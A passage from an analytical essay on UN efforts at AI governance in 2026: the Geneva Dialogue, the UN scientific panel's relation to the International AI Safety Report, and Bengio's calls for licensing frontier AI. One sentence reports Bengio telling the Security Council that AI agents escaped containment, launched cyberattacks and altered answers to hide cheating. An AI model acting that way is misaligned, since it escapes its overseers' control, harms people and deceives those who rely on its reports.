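The United States took part, but only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. For the EU, Roberto Viola, the European Commission's senior official for digital policy, stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Viola endorsed a scientific assessment more directly than Strickland did, but this committed the EU to little, since it already had a law on frontier models and a nominee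 on Bengio's panel.

Most governments wanted practical help from the UN. In the consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use and oversee AI. Most other groups put safety first. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, said in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that frontier developers are concentrated in two countries and that developing countries fear falling so far behind that they can never catch up.

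Because the UN panel covered farming, schools, languages and jobs as well as loss of control and deceptive models, a government interested mainly in capacity-building can praise the panel's work and pass over the parts on frontier risk. Several participants in the Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, however, thought the panel had widened the UN's conversation from capacity-building to safety and security, and that Geneva was the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the meeting abstract.

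The Dialogue produced no known commitment on frontier AI. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The panel was created to inform the Dialogue, but its members serve until 2029, so their terms will run past the final session unless governments extend the Dialogue.

### Calls from New York and Barbados

The summer's incidents with AI agents made the UN's language more urgent. On 23 September, Bengio told the Security Council that agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He called the dangers "real and imminent" but added that the future remained uncertain and debated.

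He then made the kind of recommendations he had declined to make in July. He said governments should license frontier AI as they license medicines, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers should have to convince independent experts that a system is safe both before training it and before releasing it, report all security incidents, and carry liability insurance. He also wanted international agreements to guarantee that AI is safe by design.

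These were his own proposals, and he mentioned neither of the assessments he leads. A scientist who has documented weak safeguards can properly ask for stronger ones. But Bengio had explained in July why the roles of campaigner and chair should stay apart, and few listeners will separate them as carefully as he does. A government that already suspects the International AI Safety Report of being an argument for regulation could point to the speech. The UN panel's reputation depends less on him than the report's does, because he shares the chair of the panel with Maria Ressa but has the final say over the report.

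On a visit to Barbados in November, Guterres called for a risk framework within a year. Only the member states, not Guterres or the panel, can adopt one. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so pursuing the deadline will be up to his successor.

So far, governments at the UN have decided only to create a panel, appoint its members and hold two meetings. Licensing, compulsory incident reporting and the risk framework are still requests. Tanner and colleagues' participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models.

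### Protection or competition

In their preliminary report, the panel's members hoped that its scientific character would make the findings "resilient to political cycles". Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called them "impossible to set aside" in a United Nations press release. The history of the International AI Safety Report gives little support to either statement. Its science was just as independent, yet governments from Washington to New Delhi set it aside when they wrote their policies.

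The UN adds a more durable institution, since a hostile government can't easily remove the panel and a new summit host can't leave it off the programme. The panel's findings have also reached places the older report seldom did. The executive summary is available in six languages, and Chinese state media covered the findings.

The protection extends mainly to the headline findings. The UN panel had about six weeks to write on seven broad subjects, and it could be brief on frontier risks partly because Bengio's team had already assembled the evidence. Without that work, its members would have had to read hundreds of technical studies themselves or say less. For now the two assessments complement each other, partly because the 2026 edition has a narrower scope.

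The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report also compete for people and attention. Bengio leads both, and Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the report's panel, is also a member of the UN's. Officials who have read one long assessment of AI may not read another, and the UN's has the broader mandate and the more familiar name. The greater danger is that the UK treats the UN panel as the permanent home it wants for the report. Closing the AISI secretariat would then look like an orderly handover, although the UN panel has no equivalent of the report's hundred or so contributors and no money of its own to recruit them. Ministers have shown no sign of planning this.

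On balance, the UN panel has made governments more likely to keep hearing the main conclusions of the International AI Safety Report, but somewhat less likely to hear them from the report itself.

### A third edition

No date, scope or host for a third edition is publicly known. The first two full editions each came out about two weeks before an AI summit, and the next summit is in Geneva in 2027. The UN panel's next annual report is due in time for the Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the institute Bengio founded. If the third edition also comes out shortly before the summit, Bengio will have to finish two assessments within a few months of each other.

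The preliminary report suggests a workable division of labour, with a third edition setting out the detailed evidence on frontier AI and the UN panel taking the main points to every government. For that to work, the new edition would have to appear early enough for the panel to use it, and the UK would have to keep running the secretariat. It would also help if the panel named the edition as its source in the text.
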